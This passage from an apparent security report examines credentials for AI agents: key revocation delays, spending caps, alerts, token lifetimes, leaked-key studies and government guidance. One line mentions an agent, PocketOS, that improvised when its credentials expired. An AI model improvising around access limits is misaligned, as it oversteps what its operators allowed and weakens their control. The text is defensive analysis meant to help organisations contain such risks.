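The delay can be much longer than a few seconds. In *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, Leon created and deleted a key in each of ten trials, then sent three to five requests a second until none had succeeded for several minutes. The deleted keys kept working for 8 to 23 minutes, with a median of about 16. The success rate also varied between trials. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests still succeeded in one trial and 5% in another.

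| Credential | Delay before cancellation works fully |
|---|---|
| AWS access key | About 4 seconds |
| Google service account key | About 5 seconds |
| Google's newer Gemini key | About 1 minute |
| Google API key | 8 to 23 minutes |

Google closed Leon's report without a fix. As Leon understood it, Google considers the delay a known property of the system, not a security issue. That is hard to accept because Google's deletion page says the key can no longer make requests, and two other Google credentials stop working much sooner. Leon advises companies to assume that a deleted key works for another 30 minutes and to watch its use during that time.

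*AWS Security Digest #256* describes research in which software noticed an attempt to disable its key and created replacement identities before the change took effect, so even a four-second delay can be too long. The digest describes rules set for the whole organisation, above the individual account, as the most reliable way to contain such an intruder.

Delays can also block authorized users. In *Exploring Eventual Consistency amongst major cloud service providers*, a tester on Microsoft's cloud found that an account still couldn't run commands after logging in again. Microsoft tells users in its documentation to expect a delay of up to 15 minutes.

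An expiry time written into a token mostly avoids these problems, because each server can check it against its own clock and doesn't have to wait to hear that the token was revoked. But some "short-lived" credentials are keys with no expiry time that software deletes after use, as in model C of Hartman's CB4A draft. If the software created a Google API key for a five-minute job and then deleted it, the key might work for 28 minutes.

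A signed token with a built-in expiry may keep working after somebody cancels it, because a service can accept it without checking with the issuer. The company then has to wait for the token to expire, which is another reason to keep its lifetime short.

### Spending caps and alerts

A hard spending cap limits the loss from a stolen key, regardless of how long the key lasts or how slowly the company reacts. Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a thief used a small Mexican company's Google key to run up $82,314 in about two days. The company normally spent about $180 a month. At the thief's rate of spending, a key that expired after an hour would have limited the loss to about $1,700, and a monthly cap of $500 would have limited it to $500 if the provider had enforced it promptly.

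If a thief reaches the spending cap, the company's own agents also stop until somebody raises it. An organisation that spends heavily needs a high cap, which protects it less, though it can set a lower one for each key. Some keys can't be capped, as METR found with its free credits. Heaton recommends prepaid credit as an alternative where a provider offers it.

Alerts shorten the time to detection instead. If METR had noticed the theft within a day, the model's estimate of its loss is about $29,000, even with a permanent key. The theft from the Mexican company should have been easy to spot, because the thief was spending at nearly 7,000 times the company's usual hourly rate. With up-to-date billing data, an alert set at ten times normal daily spending would have gone off in about two minutes. But if nobody had read a midnight alert until 8 a.m., the thief would have spent another $13,700,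 so an automatic cap is better where one is available.

METR's thief was harder to notice among its large and irregular evaluations, and METR has since worked to remove alerts that were only noise.

Sometimes the AI provider notices a problem first. *Your AI Evaluator Holds Keys Worth Stealing* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how a provider alerted Comet to unusual activity involving Opik, the company's platform for testing and monitoring AI applications. An intruder had used an idle account to get 29 keys.

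In the Stony Brook test, the fastest thieves used the keys before any alert could have stopped them. Docker Hub's download counter, which an owner might watch for signs of trouble, lags by five or six minutes, and someone had used most of the keys by then.

### What short lifetimes cost

Some services issue only permanent keys. The manufacturer can keep such a key in its broker and replace it on a schedule. If the service lets software create and delete keys, the broker can make one for each job, but then it matters how long a key keeps working after it is deleted. Leon argues that a 23-minute delay is incompatible with issuing keys this way.

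New keys can also be slow to start working. In *AWS secrets engine*, a thread on HashiCorp's forum, a user found that AWS sometimes rejected keys that Vault had just created. The documentation quoted in reply suggests waiting 5 to 10 seconds or more before using them. This wait could double the length of a ten-second job, though it hardly matters for one that takes an hour.

Some tasks run longer than their tokens last. If an agent spends nine hours moving old invoices into a new system with a one-hour token, the harness or broker has to renew the token at least eight times, and the work may stop halfway if a renewal fails. An interruption is worst between two steps that belong together. For example, if the agent has created a draft payment but hasn't yet marked the invoice as processed, a restart could create a second draft. Developers can check how long a token has left before each pair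 of steps. They can also make the steps safe to repeat, as the secured invoice agent does by looking for an earlier draft with the same invoice number.

Credentials that expire often may also give agents more reasons to improvise, as the PocketOS agent did. Renewal should therefore happen outside the session, so that expiry errors never reach the model.

Programs usually renew access with a refresh token, a longer-lived secret that they trade for new access tokens so that the user doesn't have to log in every hour. If the session holds the refresh token, a thief can steal it along with the access token and keep trading it for weeks or months, so the hourly expiry gives very little protection. The company can keep the refresh token in the broker or bind it to a private key. Some authorisation servers also replace the refresh token each time a program uses it, and treat reuse of an old one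 as a sign of theft.

Short lifetimes also make every tool depend on the issuer. A company with 160 tools running around the clock would make 3,840 token requests a day with hourly tokens and 46,080 with five-minute ones. If tools wait until their tokens expire to request new ones, a 15-minute failure at the issuer interrupts about a quarter of those with hourly tokens and all of those with five-minute tokens. A tool that renews its hourly token after 30 minutes would still have a valid token throughout the same failure.

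Shortening the lifetime of METR's key from an hour to five minutes would have saved $545 per theft on average, but it would also have meant twelve times as many requests and much less tolerance for failures. An hour seems a sensible starting point for a credential whose main danger is gradual spending. A shorter lifetime makes more sense for a rare and powerful permission that an agent needs for only a minute.

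### How many organisations use them?

Reliable figures for AI agents are hard to find, and most of the available numbers cover programs' credentials in general. NHI Management Group, which sells a course on the subject, says that only 20% of organisations have formal processes for revoking API keys, that 91.6% of secrets still work five days after the owner is notified, and that 97% of programs' identities have excessive privileges. It quotes these figures from its own guide without a sample size, so they are best treated as rough signs of neglect.

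Direct tests of leaked keys are better evidence. *Researchers Uncover Thousands of Leaked AWS Keys* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Truffle Security found more than 9,300 publicly accessible AWS keys that were still active, from leaks going back to August 2022. *Researchers found 768 leaked AWS keys that still work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that 88% of the credentials the researchers tested still worked. Of those, 768 gave full control of an account, including 526 that belonged to the root user, the account's owner.

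These results show that many companies leave permanent keys working for years after a leak, and that some of those keys have the broadest possible scope. They don't show what share of companies use short-lived credentials, because a temporary key leaked in 2022 would have expired long before anyone tested it.

### Official guidance

In May 2026 the Australian Cyber Security Centre and agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published guidance on this. It recommends giving each agent its own identity with its own keys or certificates, and warns that attackers can steal keys that are static, shared between agents or poorly protected. When one agent passes authority to another, the guidance says it should set an expiry time and record the grant. It also warns against checking permissions only when a system starts, because an attacker can exploit an approval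 that is no longer valid.

According to *What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires*, an article from the access-control company Permit.io, the agencies also want short-lived credentials to replace long-lived secrets, with credentials for high-impact actions issued only when needed. The agencies also advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which may rule out an agent that drafts payments.

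The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has given similar advice. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* lists using temporary credentials where possible, granting minimum access for the shortest time, and ending elevated access once a task is complete. The phrase "where possible" allows for services that issue only permanent keys.

NIST's work on agent identity is still at the planning stage, so its nearest finished guidance is its 2020 publication on zero trust, an approach that doesn't trust a program just because it is inside a company's network. In it, NIST tells organisations to grant access one session at a time, with only the privileges the task needs. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of common security weaknesses, includes long-lived secrets and excessive privileges as separate risks in its 2025 top ten for the identities of programs.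 This fits the model, since fixing one doesn't fix the other.

After several incidents involving AI agents, the NCSC published interim advice on 20 August 2026, pending formal guidance. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the advice tells organisations to make sure they can halt an agent immediately, including by cutting off its network access. It also asks them to account for API keys, OAuth grants, SSH keys and logged-in sessions when they work out how much damage an agent could do.
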